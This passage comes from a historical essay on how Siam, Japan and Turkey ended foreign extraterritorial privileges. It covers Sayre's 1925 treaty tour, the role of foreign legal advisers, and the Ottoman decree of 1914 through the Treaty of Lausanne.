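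Unlike Kahn's, the draft did not provide for European advisers in the courts. Kahn learned of it while he was still negotiating in Bangkok, broke off the talks and left for Paris. In 1923, when Siam was still without a French treaty, Devawongse blamed Charoon for losing the one that Kahn had been ready to conclude.

Pitkin's brief supported the same demands with two more practical arguments. Britain had never promised to withdraw the European advisers once Siam completed its codes, so Siam had less reason to finish them quickly. With import duties still capped, opium had come to supply almost a quarter of the government's revenue by 1916–17. In 1917 Siam had closed Bangkok's last gambling houses without waiting for higher duties, but Pitkin wrote that giving up the opium money too would be "suicidal". He was less convincing when he described Siam's entry into the war as free of self-interest.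 Siam had set no conditions, but the king had certainly hoped for something in return.

### How Britain and France put Siam off

A British delegate assured the Siamese they would get control of their tariff, then asked for exclusive rights for British companies to prospect for oil in Siam. The delegation soon learned that Britain would not negotiate at the conference and had sent the request to London. Phya Bibadh, one of the delegates, went there to see Lord Curzon, who was running the Foreign Office, but Curzon's secretary said he was too busy. Charoon accepted that people in London were preoccupied with Europe, and wrote that Siam was "really a very small part of the world affairs".

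The French also declined to discuss a treaty at the conference. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, said the matter had nothing to do with the peace but promised to send the proposal to Washington. On 16 May 1919 the Siamese met Wilson, who was sympathetic and said the question could go to the League of Nations if necessary.

The peace settlement gave Siam one thing outright. As Suthiwartnarueput notes, the treaties of 1919 and 1920 with Germany, Austria and Hungary ended those countries' extraterritorial privileges in Siam. These were the first Western states to lose such privileges completely, though only because they had been defeated in the war.

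Siam also became a founding member of the League, which made it formally equal to the other members and gave it technical help over the next two decades. Pitkin hoped membership would also lead to treaty revision, because the League's covenant provided for reconsidering treaties that had become "inapplicable". But the League could only advise its members to reconsider a treaty, and the foreign courts in Siam kept operating in the meantime. The Ottoman Empire had been in much the same position after 1856.

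On 30 October 1919 the British Foreign Office formally refused to negotiate. It said that Britain had already conceded more than any other power and would wait until the others had signed treaties like its own of 1909. France told Charoon in December that it would not revise its commercial terms until Britain or the United States did. Kahn then offered a new protocol on jurisdiction that was worse than his proposal in Bangkok. It would have put two foreign judges on Siam's Supreme Court. Like Japan's governments after 1889, Charoon rejected foreign judges, whom he saw as an intrusion on the king's prerogative.

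### The American treaty of 1920

The United States was the easiest of the three powers to persuade. It had no colony next to Siam, and the Presbyterian mission board had supported Westengard's proposals in 1909. The State Department had drafted most of a treaty before the war. Oblas therefore argues that the war did not cause the Americans to negotiate, though it probably led them to resume talks sooner after the armistice.

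In December 1919 Secretary of State Lansing told the Siamese minister in Washington, Phya Prabha Karavongse, that the United States accepted Siam's right to set its own duties. Lansing's successor, Colby, confirmed this in May 1920 in *The Secretary of State to the Siamese Minister (Karavongse)*, but said the United States would accept higher duties only to the extent that every other country with special tariff rights agreed to them freely and without receiving anything in return. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* (1920), Karavongse had already argued that the Americans would risk nothing by going first, because Siam would guarantee them most-favoured-nation treatment.

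Colby's condition closely resembled the one that had made the 1878 American convention with Japan useless. It was stricter in that the United States would not have to follow if Britain agreed to higher duties in exchange for oil rights.

The United States gave up more on jurisdiction. Under the treaty and protocol signed on 16 December 1920, Americans would come before the ordinary Siamese courts, and Siam did not have to seat European advisers beside the judges. But the United States kept a right of evocation, which let its officials take a case against an American away from a Siamese court, until five years after Siam had issued all its codes. Karavongse had asked for this right to end when the codes were issued, and Colby replied that Wilson himself had refused.

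This clause deeply distressed Devawongse. Britain's right covered only the International Courts and would end once the codes were in force. He feared that Britain would not negotiate further once it saw that the Americans had kept a broader right for longer. Charoon, James and Siam's ministers in Washington and London persuaded him to accept the clause.

The right of evocation proved less troublesome than he expected. Siam finished its codes in 1935, so the Americans could have kept the right until 1940. But when Siam gave notice in 1936 that it was ending the treaty, it called the right "theoretical and unused" in a note published by the Office of the Historian.

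### Did the war pay?

Stevenson calls Siam's entry the most successful intervention of 1917, judged by its aims, and Hell considers its political gains remarkable. Oblas is more sceptical, with good reason. The United States had been close to signing a new treaty before the war, and the 1916 draft seems to have been at least as favourable as the treaty of 1920. Britain and France showed no gratitude in their treaty policy, although Siam had fought beside them. Britain signed a new treaty only on 14 July 1925, almost eight years after Siam declared war, and the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom and Siam* (1926) records that the two governments exchanged ratifications the following March. France also signed in 1925. Oblas attributes these agreements partly to the American precedent and the personal diplomacy of James's successor, Francis Sayre, and less to the war.

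The American treaty was still useful because it gave Siam a model to show the other powers. The war also ended German and Austro-Hungarian privileges in Siam and brought the country into the League of Nations. The earlier talks with Washington could not have achieved either result.

Siam might have obtained more from France by asking for concessions in 1917, when French diplomats wanted it to join the war. This would probably not have worked with Britain, which had not wanted Siam in the war and so had little reason to offer anything in return for its help.

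## Foreign lawyers who negotiated for Siam and Japan

Americans in Siamese service argued much of Siam's case for new treaties. Eldon James helped negotiate the 1920 treaty with the United States, and Francis Sayre toured Europe in 1924 and 1925 to persuade the governments that had not yet agreed. Japan also hired foreign lawyers, mostly to draft laws and give legal opinions.

Both countries needed people who knew European law, because the powers judged them by it. Prince Devawongse also wanted advice on legal questions that were hard to research in Bangkok. But almost anyone qualified came from a country whose privileges Siam wanted to end, and might put that country's interests first.

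### From a Belgian to Americans

Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a former Belgian interior minister and a founder of the Institute of International Law, became Siam's general adviser in 1892. He served through the French blockade of 1893 and the first court reforms, and died in January 1902. His brother Albéric Rolin later defended Belgium's right to try Joris, a Belgian whom an Ottoman court had condemned.

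That spring Phya Suriyanuwat, the Siamese minister in Paris, began looking for a new adviser. Oblas's *Treaty Revision and the Role of the American Foreign Affairs Adviser 1909-1925* uses Siamese archives to explain the minister's choice. Suriyanuwat considered a Dutchman but suspected that he would conspire with the French for personal gain. He preferred an American because the United States had opposed other powers' encroachments on China. The United States had also just taken the Philippines, so its influence in Asia was likely to grow. He hoped that an American adviser would win its sympathy for Siam.

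The American government had no direct part in these appointments. According to Numnonda's *The American Foreign Affairs Advisers in Thailand, 1917-1940*, Siamese ministers abroad chose from candidates recommended by former advisers or the dean of Harvard Law School. Edward Strobel, Jens Westengard, James and Sayre all taught law at Harvard.

### What Strobel, Westengard and Padoux did

Strobel had been an American diplomat in Ecuador and Chile. During the talks for the French treaty of 1907, he favoured giving up Battambang and Siem Reap to remove a source of friction, though Devawongse, not Strobel, signed the treaty. Strobel then opened talks with Ralph Paget, the British minister. He died in January 1908, and Westengard, who had come to Siam as his assistant, continued the talks until the British treaty was signed in 1909.

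Westengard approached the American minister, Hamilton King, on his own initiative that year. King warned him that American missionaries held land without clear title and feared what Siamese courts might do about it. Westengard got his government's approval to offer them proper papers, which helped win over the Presbyterian mission board.

Westengard also urged Devawongse to accept the American offer on the tariff. He argued that "piecemeal revision" meant "heavy prices for slight advantage". If Siam settled for a slightly higher tariff, each power would keep a right that Siam would later have to make concessions to recover. Devawongse refused because he cared more about the courts. Westengard could start negotiations and recommend terms, but Devawongse made the final decision.

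In 1905 the Siamese government put Georges Padoux, a Frenchman, in charge of the penal code committee, which Prince Rajburi, the minister of justice, had led since 1897. After the first codes came out in 1908, Padoux served until 1914 as head of a commission to draft the rest. Suthiwartnarueput says the drafters compared existing Siamese law with the main foreign codes, subject by subject, instead of copying any one of them.

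### Sayre in Paris

Sayre, Woodrow Wilson's son-in-law, came to Bangkok in 1923 for a year. In March 1924 Japan signed a treaty with the same tariff condition as the American one, so Siam still needed the free consent of ten European governments before it could raise its duties.

In May Sayre told King Vajiravudh that he had to leave, partly because of his children's health. The king remarked that talks with the European envoys in Bangkok had repeatedly failed. Sayre suggested going directly to Europe, and the king asked whether he would do it himself. Sayre travelled as the king's plenipotentiary, with orders to obtain control of the courts and the tariff. He had prepared a draft with Prince Traidos, the new foreign minister, and worked with the Siamese minister in each capital.

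He began with France, where the talks were furthest advanced. In 1923 France had agreed to negotiate on the American model, but it also asked for Frenchmen to keep their places on the code commission, for more French legal advisers, and for French lessons in Siamese schools. The French memorandum denied that this was a "compensatory benefit or privilege", which the American treaty ruled out. Siam granted all these requests, but it would not let France have both European advisers on the bench and the right of evocation, because the Americans had only the right of evocation.

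Sayre reached Paris early in December 1924 and found that the French read several clauses of the agreed draft differently. He went through the draft again with Fernand Pila, the French minister to Siam, who was home on leave and supported the treaty. They planned to sign at the end of January 1925.

A few days before the signing, news came that a Siamese man had attacked a Frenchwoman in the province of Rajburi. The French chargé in Bangkok blamed anti-foreign feeling. An investigation found that the attacker had been drunk, but the Siamese had forgotten to assign the investigation a foreign legal adviser, a step Sayre had considered essential. France signed on 14 February and reserved the right to ask for more safeguards if the trial gave it cause. The treaty moved French citizens from their consular court to Siam's International Courts, and then to its ordinary courts once all the codes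 were in force. France kept the right of evocation over its citizens for five years after that.

### Sayre in London

Britain was harder to persuade because it had the largest trade in Siam, and its subjects had been able to own land and live anywhere there since 1909, so Siam had little left to offer. Friends introduced Sayre to Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, who saw him on 23 and 24 February. Chamberlain offered to let import duties rise from 3 to 5 per cent, but he wanted to leave the courts as they were until five years after Siam finished its legal codes, and only then consider giving up jurisdiction.

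Sayre replied that the American terms would protect British subjects better than the treaty of 1909. Britain's existing right of evocation shrank with each new code, while the American right was broader and would last longer. Britain would lose its right to have European advisers in court, but Siam had no plans to dismiss them, and many were British. In practice, Britain would have both the advisers and the broader right of evocation.

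Sayre had based his main argument on the clause that distressed Devawongse in 1920. The clause did Siam little harm, because consuls almost never used their power to take over cases. According to Siam's own figures, the British consul took over none between 1909 and 1919. The advisers and the consul's opinions on appeals affected ordinary trials far more, and Britain would lose its treaty right to both.

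Sayre pointed out that Siam was a country of farmers who needed cheap manufactured goods, so high tariffs would hurt them more than British merchants. He would not sign a treaty without tariff autonomy, because the American, Japanese and French concessions all depended on Britain's consent, but he was willing to discuss a separate commercial agreement.

Chamberlain said he now saw the matter differently and asked Sayre to repeat his case to the other departments. Sayre wrote home that the more officials he met, the more he noticed "their entire ignorance of the real Siamese situation". On 6 March he argued before the Foreign Office, the Board of Trade, the Colonial Office and the India Office together, and they agreed to negotiate. By the end of the month he had drafts he thought better than Siam had dared to ask for.

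Sayre left for other capitals while Bangkok studied the drafts. On 8 June, the day the Netherlands signed its treaty, he learned that Robert Greg, the British minister in Bangkok, had sent London a list of objections. Greg wanted promises that Siam would keep its legal advisers in the same posts, reserve the position of judicial adviser for a Briton and hire an English teacher for the law school. He also wanted Siam to say that it had no present plans to raise export duties on rice, teak or tin. Sayre hurried back and persuaded the British to drop or soften most of this.

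### The treaties of July 1925 and the end of the tour

Chamberlain and Phya Prabha Karawongse, the Siamese minister in London, signed for their governments on 14 July. The treaty, as published by the UK Foreign Office, ended the old system of jurisdiction as soon as the two sides exchanged ratifications. Until five years after all the codes were in force, British officials could still take over a case against a British subject from any court except the Supreme Court. In such cases they had to apply Siamese law wherever a Siamese code covered the matter. Britain recognized Siam's right to set its own duties, on the same condition as the Americans. The treaty would last at least ten years, and the land Siam had ceded in 1909 stayed British.

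A second treaty, on commerce, limited duties on certain British goods to 5 per cent for ten years. In separate notes, Siam promised to keep employing a reasonable number of European legal advisers, including a fair share of Britons, and to hire the English law teacher. It also said that appointing a judicial adviser who was not British would "probably be impracticable". The two governments agreed that the notes were not part of the treaties. Like the French list, the notes gave a foreign power something in return without calling it compensation.

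Spain and Portugal signed treaties with Siam in August 1925, Denmark in September and Sweden in December. Italy, Belgium and Norway followed between May and July 1926. In March 1927 Siam brought in its new tariff, more than seventy years after Bowring's treaty.

### The completed codes and the equal treaties

Siam issued its civil and commercial code in stages from 1926. The last two books, on the family and inheritance, came into force on 1 October 1935 together with new codes of procedure and a new law on the courts. The International Courts closed the same day. The right of evocation was due to run until 1940, but on 5 November 1936 Siam gave every treaty power a year's notice that it was ending the existing treaties, and enclosed a draft of a new one. Pridi Phanomyong, a leader of the revolution that had ended absolute monarchy in 1932, conducted the negotiations as foreign minister,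 with American advisers in a smaller role.

Switzerland signed first, on 4 November 1937, and Belgium, Sweden and Denmark signed the next day. The United States signed on 13 November, after a dispute over land. It had wanted Americans to have the same right to own land as Siamese citizens, but Siam feared that it would then have to give the Japanese the same right, and that they would set up farming colonies. The two governments agreed that Siam would grant land rights only to Americans from states that gave Siamese the same rights.

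Britain was the first to give up evocation, on 23 November. In return, Siam promised to submit to its parliament, within a year, a bill on cases involving foreign legal systems. The American right lapsed on 1 October 1938, and after that no foreign official could take a case from a Siamese court. Suthiwartnarueput dates the end of extraterritoriality to 27 January 1939, when France became the last power to exchange ratifications. However, France had already promised in December 1937 not to use its right.

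### Boissonade's opinion against foreign judges

According to Traces de France's *Le bras de la justice française* (2017), Japan began hiring French jurists because the official translating French law wanted to study in France and his minister, Etō Shimpei, feared losing him for a long time. Etō proposed bringing a French jurist to Japan instead. Georges Bousquet came in 1872, and Gustave Boissonade, who taught law in Paris, came a year later.

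Boissonade drafted codes and trained many of Japan's first modern lawyers. He also studied the arrangements that the powers might offer Japan. Officials had translated the rules of Egypt's mixed courts in 1874, and Japanese jurists asked him to lecture on the history of consular jurisdiction. According to the Ambassade du Japon en France's *Gustave Boissonade, le père du droit moderne japonais*, when Inoue Kaoru's plan for foreign judges was close to agreement in 1887, Boissonade objected that Japan could not hand judicial power to foreigners. His opinion became known and strengthened the opposition that defeated the plan.

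Boissonade's advice could carry unusual weight because he was a foreigner and nobody could attribute his objection to nationalism. He may also have had a personal interest in opposing Inoue's plan, which would have let foreign governments approve codes he was drafting.

Two other foreigners held important posts in Japan. The German jurist Hermann Roesler arrived in 1878, drafted a commercial code and advised on the constitution of 1889. Henry Denison, an American, advised the Foreign Ministry from 1880 until he died in 1914.

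Japanese jurists took over the drafting fairly quickly. In 1893, twenty years after Boissonade's arrival, the government assigned three Japanese professors to rewrite his civil code. In Siam, a Frenchman, R. Guyon, still headed the drafting department in 1923, twenty-six years after the work had begun. Siam was slower partly because Britain and France had made employing their lawyers a condition, or nearly a condition, of better treaties.

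### Whom did the advisers serve?

Oblas compares the relationship between the American advisers and Siam to that of lawyer and client. The best evidence for this is a 1916 complaint by William Hornibrook, the American minister in Bangkok, that Westengard had given his legation neither information nor support. Hornibrook added that 177 British subjects had obtained government posts during Westengard's time, while the number of American officials had fallen sharply.

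Westengard's loyalty was easier because his country wanted little from Siam. In 1909 only 155 Americans lived there, nearly all of them missionaries, and direct trade with the United States made up about 3 per cent of Siam's foreign trade. A British or French adviser would have faced harder choices. Among the Americans, Wolcott Pitkin, the adviser from 1915 to 1917, came closest to a conflict of interest, if he was the Pitkin who relayed the American offer for the seized German ships.

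By 1935 Sayre was a US assistant secretary of state, on the other side of the negotiations with Siam. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Siamese Minister (Abhibal Rajamaitre)*, Cordell Hull mentions the minister's "recent oral discussions with Mr. Sayre" about Siam's draft treaty. Hull agreed to end evocation only if the two governments settled the rest of the treaty.

Some advisers brought their own ideas of progress, but their employers could ignore them. Boissonade wanted Japan to adopt trial by jury, but the country's new criminal procedure had no jury. Kirby's *Robert Beadon and the Japanese Jury System Debate of 1878–1880* traces Boissonade's dispute with the official Inoue Kowashi and a further opinion by an Englishman, Beadon. Sayre was more accommodating. When Siam's new king, Prajadhipok, asked him in 1926 how the country should be governed, he drafted a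 twelve-article constitution that left supreme power with the king.

An adviser's employers could also disagree among themselves. Boissonade opposed a plan that Japan's foreign minister was negotiating. In 1919 Prince Charoon wanted to send James from Paris to Washington, but Devawongse ordered James back to Bangkok if he was no longer needed in Europe. The delegates had to telegraph again for permission.

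### Who gets the credit?

Sayre has received much of the credit in Siam. The king gave him the title Phya Kalyanamaitri, which Westengard had also held, and when he returned in 1953 a choir sang in his honour at an official dinner. Suthiwartnarueput, who consulted him and used his private papers, credits Sayre's "singular efforts" for the treaties that followed the British one. Numnonda also praises him warmly.

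Oblas gives more credit to the Siamese. Charoon handled the French talks from 1919 to 1923, and Oblas says that only questions of wording remained when Sayre arrived. That account understates the trouble Sayre met in Paris, but Charoon and Pila had done most of the work. Sayre played a larger part in London. Foreign Office officials told him that "nobody was more surprised than they" that Britain was signing, because they had meant to keep Britain's rights until Siam finished its legal codes.

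Oblas also rejects Kenneth Young's suggestion that Siam used American advisers as bait for Western governments. If that had been the plan, King Vajiravudh would hardly have abolished the title of general adviser over American protests when Pitkin took over. Traidos, Charoon and Prabha, who directed the later advisers, had learned from the earlier ones as student assistants in the adviser's office, where all three began their careers.

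Numnonda's claim that America led the way "as always" in 1937 does not fit the dates, because four European countries signed before America did and Britain gave up evocation first.

Boissonade's reputation has grown in a similar way. Japan's embassy in Paris calls him the father of modern Japanese law, and Traces de France calls him the founding father of the civil code, although his own version never took effect. In *ボワソナード・ウィグモア・慶應*, a lecture for the bicentenary of Boissonade's birth, Iwatani (2026) recalls rushing out as a student to buy a Japanese biography with "father of modern Japanese law" in its title. Jaluzot (2026) writes in *Boissonade et la modernisation doctrinale en France au XIXe siècle* that people in France remember him for his work in Japan and have almost entirely forgotten his place in French legal scholarship.

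## Turkey from the cancelled capitulations of 1914 to the Treaty of Lausanne

On 9 September 1914, with most of Europe at war, the Ottoman government tried to end the capitulations by decree, whereas Siam ended its foreign courts by persuading each treaty power in turn. The government told the foreign embassies that all financial, economic, judicial and administrative privileges under the capitulations would cease on 1 October. The historian Aimee Genell writes in *From Law to Force* (2026) that newspapers from Istanbul to Baghdad celebrated the decree as "independence" and the end of "slavery".

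### The decree and the protests

Foreign diplomats had expected Turkey to cancel the capitulations. On 7 August Morgenthau (1914), in *The Ambassador in Turkey (Morgenthau) to the Secretary of State*, told Washington of fears that it would use the war to do so. The day before, according to Ak (2026), in *Amerikan Diplomatik Belgelerine Göre Osmanlı Devleti'nin Kapitülasyonları Kaldırması*, the grand vizier, Said Halim Pasha, had discussed letting two German warships through the Dardanelles in return for German support in ending the capitulations. When the Italian embassy complained that officials were already ignoring the capitulations, the interior minister answered that it was shameful to mention them at such a time.

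Enver Pasha, the war minister, asked Morgenthau for American support and offered to put American judges in Turkish courts. Morgenthau thought the idea impractical and was willing to discuss customs duties but not jurisdiction.

In his note, Said Halim repeated the old Ottoman argument that the sultans had granted the privileges freely and could withdraw them. He wrote that foreigners had turned temporary favours into permanent rights, and that Ottoman subjects paid heavy taxes that foreigners escaped. He said that from October the general principles of international law would govern the empire's foreign relations, and that the government was ready to negotiate new commercial treaties. The Ottoman ambassador in Washington made a narrower case, according to an American newspaper kept by the University of Oregon Libraries (1914). He said the treaties of 1830 and 1862 with the United States remained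 in force and that the decree removed only the extraterritorial rights that Americans claimed through a most-favoured-nation clause.

All six European great powers protested, although five of them were at war with one another. At the Italian ambassador's initiative, they objected in a note that one party could not cancel an agreement without the other's consent. The Taranaki Daily News' *In the Balkans* (1914) reported that the German and Austrian replies differed in wording but not in purpose. Morgenthau considered the note too weak to copy, and reported that Ottoman officials had deliberately picked a moment when the powers could not combine against them. On 16 September, in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador* (1914), the American secretary of state denied that a unilateral act could affect American rights.

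The law on withdrawing from treaties was awkward for both sides. In 1871 the powers, including the Ottoman Empire, had declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the other parties' agreement. British residents of Constantinople later quoted it against the Turks in a memorandum of 1922–23 (*The Capitulations*, Qatar Digital Library). But the powers had issued the declaration just after Russia repudiated the Black Sea clauses of 1856, and they then let Russia have what it wanted. The American law journal editorial *The Attempt of Turkey to Abrogate the Capitulations* pointed out that Turkey was following Russia's example by acting while other powers were at war.

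The editorial added that the United States had not always waited for legal reform before giving up its courts. In Tunis and Madagascar, for example, it had given them up after a European power established a protectorate and installed its own courts. But it had consented in every case.

Morgenthau reported that on 1 October officials closed the foreign post offices and raised customs duties without incident. They were less prepared to judge foreigners. In Aleppo they threatened to arrest an American named Brewster over an offence from April, and the justice minister had to promise Morgenthau that he would stop the case. Two weeks later, Morgenthau wrote that the government was only then working out how to treat foreigners. The British chamber of commerce reported that an official commission had advised leaving foreigners' "personal actions" to the consular courts until the empire had procedures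 like those in Europe. The government's own experts therefore accepted part of the objection that the powers had been making since 1856.

### The family law of 1917

The war removed the enemy consuls, and Germany gave up its privileges in treaties signed in January 1917, when it badly needed the Ottoman army. But the Ottoman state still did not control all the courts in its territory. Christian and Jewish authorities decided marriage and divorce among their own people, and the powers had long used their claim to protect Ottoman Christians as a reason to intervene.

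In October 1917 the government issued a family law for Muslims, Christians and Jews. It kept separate rules for each religion but transferred family cases from bishops and rabbis to courts under the Ministry of Justice. It also allowed a wife to write into her marriage contract that her husband could not take a second wife. The 1914 decree had ended the consuls' authority over foreigners, and this law was supposed to complete the work by ending the religious communities' authority over Ottoman subjects.

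The law lasted less than two years in Constantinople. Allied forces occupied the city after the armistice of 1918, and in 1919 the sultan's government repealed the law under pressure from the occupiers and the religious communities. The British residents soon wrote that no existing Turkish law could give them justice in marriage, divorce or inheritance.

### Sèvres and the war that overturned it

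On 10 August 1920 the sultan's delegates signed the Treaty of Sèvres. The empire would lose its Arab provinces. Greece would take eastern Thrace and administer Smyrna (now Izmir), which could ask to join Greece after five years. Much of the north-east would go to an independent Armenia, and the Kurdish areas would have autonomy and could later seek independence. An international commission would control the Straits.

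A second commission, with British, French and Italian members, would have to approve the Ottoman budget and any new loan. Foreign creditors had collected certain taxes since 1881, but now foreign governments would supervise all state spending.

The treaty also restored the capitulations and extended them to Allied states that had lacked them before the war. Representatives of Britain, France, Italy and Japan would then design a new judicial system, possibly with mixed courts that included foreign judges. Japan had refused to have foreign judges in its own courts.

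By then the sultan did not control most of Anatolia. Greek troops had landed at Smyrna in May 1919, and Mustafa Kemal, an Ottoman general, had organized the resistance. His supporters opened a Grand National Assembly in Ankara in April 1920 and rejected Sèvres. In March 1921 Soviet Russia signed a treaty with Ankara declaring the capitulations void, and that October France made a separate agreement and withdrew from southern Anatolia. In August 1922 the nationalist army broke the Greek front, and on 9 September it entered Smyrna.

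Britain could have fought on to enforce Sèvres, but the Allied public wanted peace and the Allies no longer had the money or troops for another war, according to *Lozan Barış Konferansı'nda Kapitülasyonlar Meselesi ve İsmet Paşa* (Cevizliler and Akbulut, 2019). Turkey recovered eastern Thrace without a battle under an armistice signed at Mudanya on 11 October.

French merchants in Constantinople saw how their position had changed. Their chamber of commerce recalled that the Turks had been "frightened and subdued" in 1918, when the Allies could have organized the country as they liked. It complained that the Turks now thought themselves the greatest military nation in the world because the Greek army had collapsed in front of them. It also blamed France and Italy for saying so openly that they would never fight Turkey.

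### The argument at Lausanne

The Lausanne peace conference opened on 20 November 1922. A newspaper account on Papers Past compares the earlier post-war treaties to sentences that the victors read out to a condemned man, and says Lausanne was very different. The Turkish delegates came as victors over Greece, although the Allies still treated them as losers of the world war. The Assembly had instructed the delegates to break off the talks rather than accept the capitulations, but the Allies had agreed beforehand to keep the capitulations in modified form.

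İsmet Pasha, who led the delegation, was a general with no experience of diplomacy before Mudanya, and he later blamed some of his difficulties on this. He recalled that professional diplomats put every claim in the proper form, while he gave them the short, dry answers of a soldier.

The Italian delegate, Marquis Garroni, made the Allied case on 2 December. He conceded that the capitulations restricted an independent state's sovereignty, but said that foreigners had built up businesses relying on them and that Turkey needed foreign enterprise to develop its resources. He argued that Turkey should therefore replace the capitulations with laws and courts that foreigners could trust.

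Foreign merchants in Constantinople were more demanding. In October the British, French and Italian chambers of commerce had suggested that, if Turkish pride required it, the Allies could declare the capitulations abolished and then re-establish the same rights "under another form", perhaps strengthening them. The merchants were willing to pay the same taxes as Turks but wanted to keep their protection from Turkish courts, arrests and searches.

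The British residents had some reason to be afraid. They remembered powerful officials under Abdülhamid who extorted money and banished people without trial, and they put British wartime losses in Turkey at well over £15 million. But they also argued that a Turk should judge foreigners only when he treated his own subjects justly, without saying who would decide when that time had come.

İsmet treated Garroni's words about sovereignty as a binding admission and refused to accept any special regime in place of the capitulations. In late December the US State Department telegram *The Special Mission at Lausanne to the Secretary of State* described him as "absolutely unyielding". Richard Child, the American observer, told the conference that it was not enough for the Turkish government to believe that foreigners had security, because "foreigners themselves must feel that it exists". By that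 test, Turkey could never be sure its laws were good enough, since the judgment depended on the feelings of people who wanted to keep their privileges.

### The breakdown and the settlement

By late January Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, had lost patience with the debates. In his *Papers written by Curzon on the Near and Middle East* (1923), he describes how he and his French and Italian colleagues agreed to present a complete draft treaty, give the Turks five days to study it and then leave. They would still discuss details but not principles. On 30 January the French government approached Ankara separately. Curzon believed that İsmet had been about to accept, but he was hardly impartial about French conduct, because Britain and France were also quarrelling over Germany.

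On 4 February İsmet accepted the Allied frontier in Thrace and the demilitarization of the Straits, and proposed that Turkey and Britain settle the future of Mosul, in northern Mesopotamia, within a year. He rejected the Allied terms on the economy and the courts. Papers Past's *Not Signed* reports that Curzon argued with him for hours, partly about foreign legal advisers, and delayed his special train three times. Just before ten that night the French delegate, Maurice Bompard, ran into the station to say that a last attempt had failed. Like Siam's negotiators, İsmet was more willing to compromise on land than on jurisdiction.

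The two sides were already close, however. On 19 February Curzon recorded a French report that İsmet seemed ready to accept an Italian compromise on the courts. Sir Horace Rumbold replaced Curzon when the conference resumed in April. According to The Spectator (1923), he warned the Turks on 4 May not to treat the February offer of legal counsellors as the Allies' final position. At the end of the month İsmet proposed that the authorities immediately inform these counsellors of any arrest or prosecution of a foreigner. According to the Timaru Herald's *Judicial Regime* (1923), a settlement seemed near, though Britain was still opposed.

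The delegates signed the treaty on 24 July 1923. In Article 28, each party accepted "the complete abolition of the Capitulations in Turkey in every respect" (*Treaty of Peace with Turkey, and Other Instruments*, 1923, Qatar Digital Library). The article does not specify whether the abolition dated from 1914 or 1923. Turkey could therefore claim that the Allies had at last recognized its decree, while the Allies could regard the abolition as something they had granted.

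### What Turkey still conceded

The Turkish delegates signed a separate declaration on the administration of justice the same day. In the text published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they first asserted that Turkey could give foreigners good justice "without any kind of foreign interference". They then promised that Turkey would employ European legal counsellors for at least five years. Turkey would choose them from a list drawn up by the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague, and they had to come from countries that had stayed out of the war.

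The counsellors would work in Constantinople and Smyrna under the minister of justice and help to draft new laws. They could watch trials and receive complaints, but they could not interfere with the judges. In those two districts the authorities had to tell a counsellor immediately after any search or arrest, so he could protest against an arrest but not prevent it. This was much less than Siam had granted Britain in 1909.

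A seven-year convention on residence and jurisdiction also provided that family cases between non-Muslim foreigners would normally go to courts in their own countries. Although the consuls lost their courts, Turkish judges therefore did not yet have jurisdiction over every dispute between foreigners in Turkey.

Turkey also could not set its own tariff until a commercial convention expired in 1929. The convention held import duties to the rates of the Ottoman tariff of 1916, with fixed multipliers to allow for inflation. The settlement required Turkey to take on a share of the old Ottoman debt, but it dropped the foreign commission that the Treaty of Sèvres had proposed to control Turkey's budget.

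### Did Turkey move from law to force?

Genell sees the 1914 decree as a profound change in Ottoman policy after decades of legal reform and negotiation. The decree, in her words, "valued power over negotiation and law". The powers did not give up their courts for almost a decade, most of it spent at war.

The order of events supports her argument. The powers kept their privileges under the capitulations even after the Ottomans adopted new law codes, and the 1914 decree cancelling those privileges held only until the Ottoman army lost in 1918. The powers agreed to abolish them after another Turkish army had won, while Turkey still had the courts that they had called inadequate.

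Law still mattered alongside force. The Ottoman government defended its 1914 decree with a legal argument, and nine years later Turkey still wanted the powers' signatures. Without them, any state that recovered its strength could have claimed that its old rights had never lapsed. To get the signatures, Turkey accepted the counsellors and the limits on its tariff.

The republic that replaced the empire in October 1923 adopted European law faster than the Ottomans had. In 1926 it took its civil code from Switzerland and its penal code from Italy, and introduced a commercial code that drew on several European ones. In 1927 it added a code of civil procedure based on that of the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel, and in 1929 a code of criminal procedure based on Germany's. The civil code banned polygamy and put marriage and divorce under one secular law for every religion, which went well beyond the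 family law of 1917.

Law reform sped up after the powers gave up their courts, which suggests that the republic's leaders wanted secular, state-run law for their own reasons and not mainly to please the powers. Victory may also have made it easier to borrow foreign law, because opponents could less plausibly say that the government was obeying foreigners. Outside pressure had not disappeared, however. In June 1924 a member of the British Parliament complained that foreigners no longer had an effective guarantee that Turkish courts would uphold commercial agreements (Hansard, 1924). The convention on foreigners would also expire in a few years, and the powers would find it harder to demand new safeguards from a country that used Swiss law.

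A collision at sea soon tested the jurisdiction over foreigners that Turkey had won by war. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, a Turkish court tried the French officer who had been on watch and sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected, and the two countries took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In September 1927 the judges divided six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. Forty years earlier, when the Normanton sank off Japan, only a British court could try her British captain.

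### The human cost

Turkey's route to recognition was far more destructive than Siam's. In 1915 and 1916 the Ottoman government deported and massacred its Armenian subjects. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. During the same months the government was trying to end every foreign claim to protect Ottoman Christians, though the decree of 1914 did not cause the genocide. In the war of 1919–22 the retreating Greek army burned towns in western Anatolia. After Turkish troops took Smyrna, a fire destroyed the city's Greek and Armenian quarters and killed thousands.

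On 30 January 1923 Greece and Turkey signed a convention at Lausanne for a compulsory exchange of Orthodox Christians in Turkey and Muslims in Greece. None of them could return without permission. The convention selected people by religion alone, so Greece received Christians who spoke only Turkish, and Turkey received Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete. About 1.2 million Christians and nearly 400,000 Muslims lost their homes. Most of the Christians had already fled before the signing, and the convention kept them from going back.

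Five days after this agreement, the conference broke down, partly over legal safeguards for a much smaller number of foreigners. The convention exempted Muslims in western Thrace and Greeks who had settled in Constantinople before the end of October 1918. The two governments disagreed about which Greeks counted as "established" in the city, and in February 1925 the world court advised on the word's meaning.

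## Did the reforming states remain themselves?

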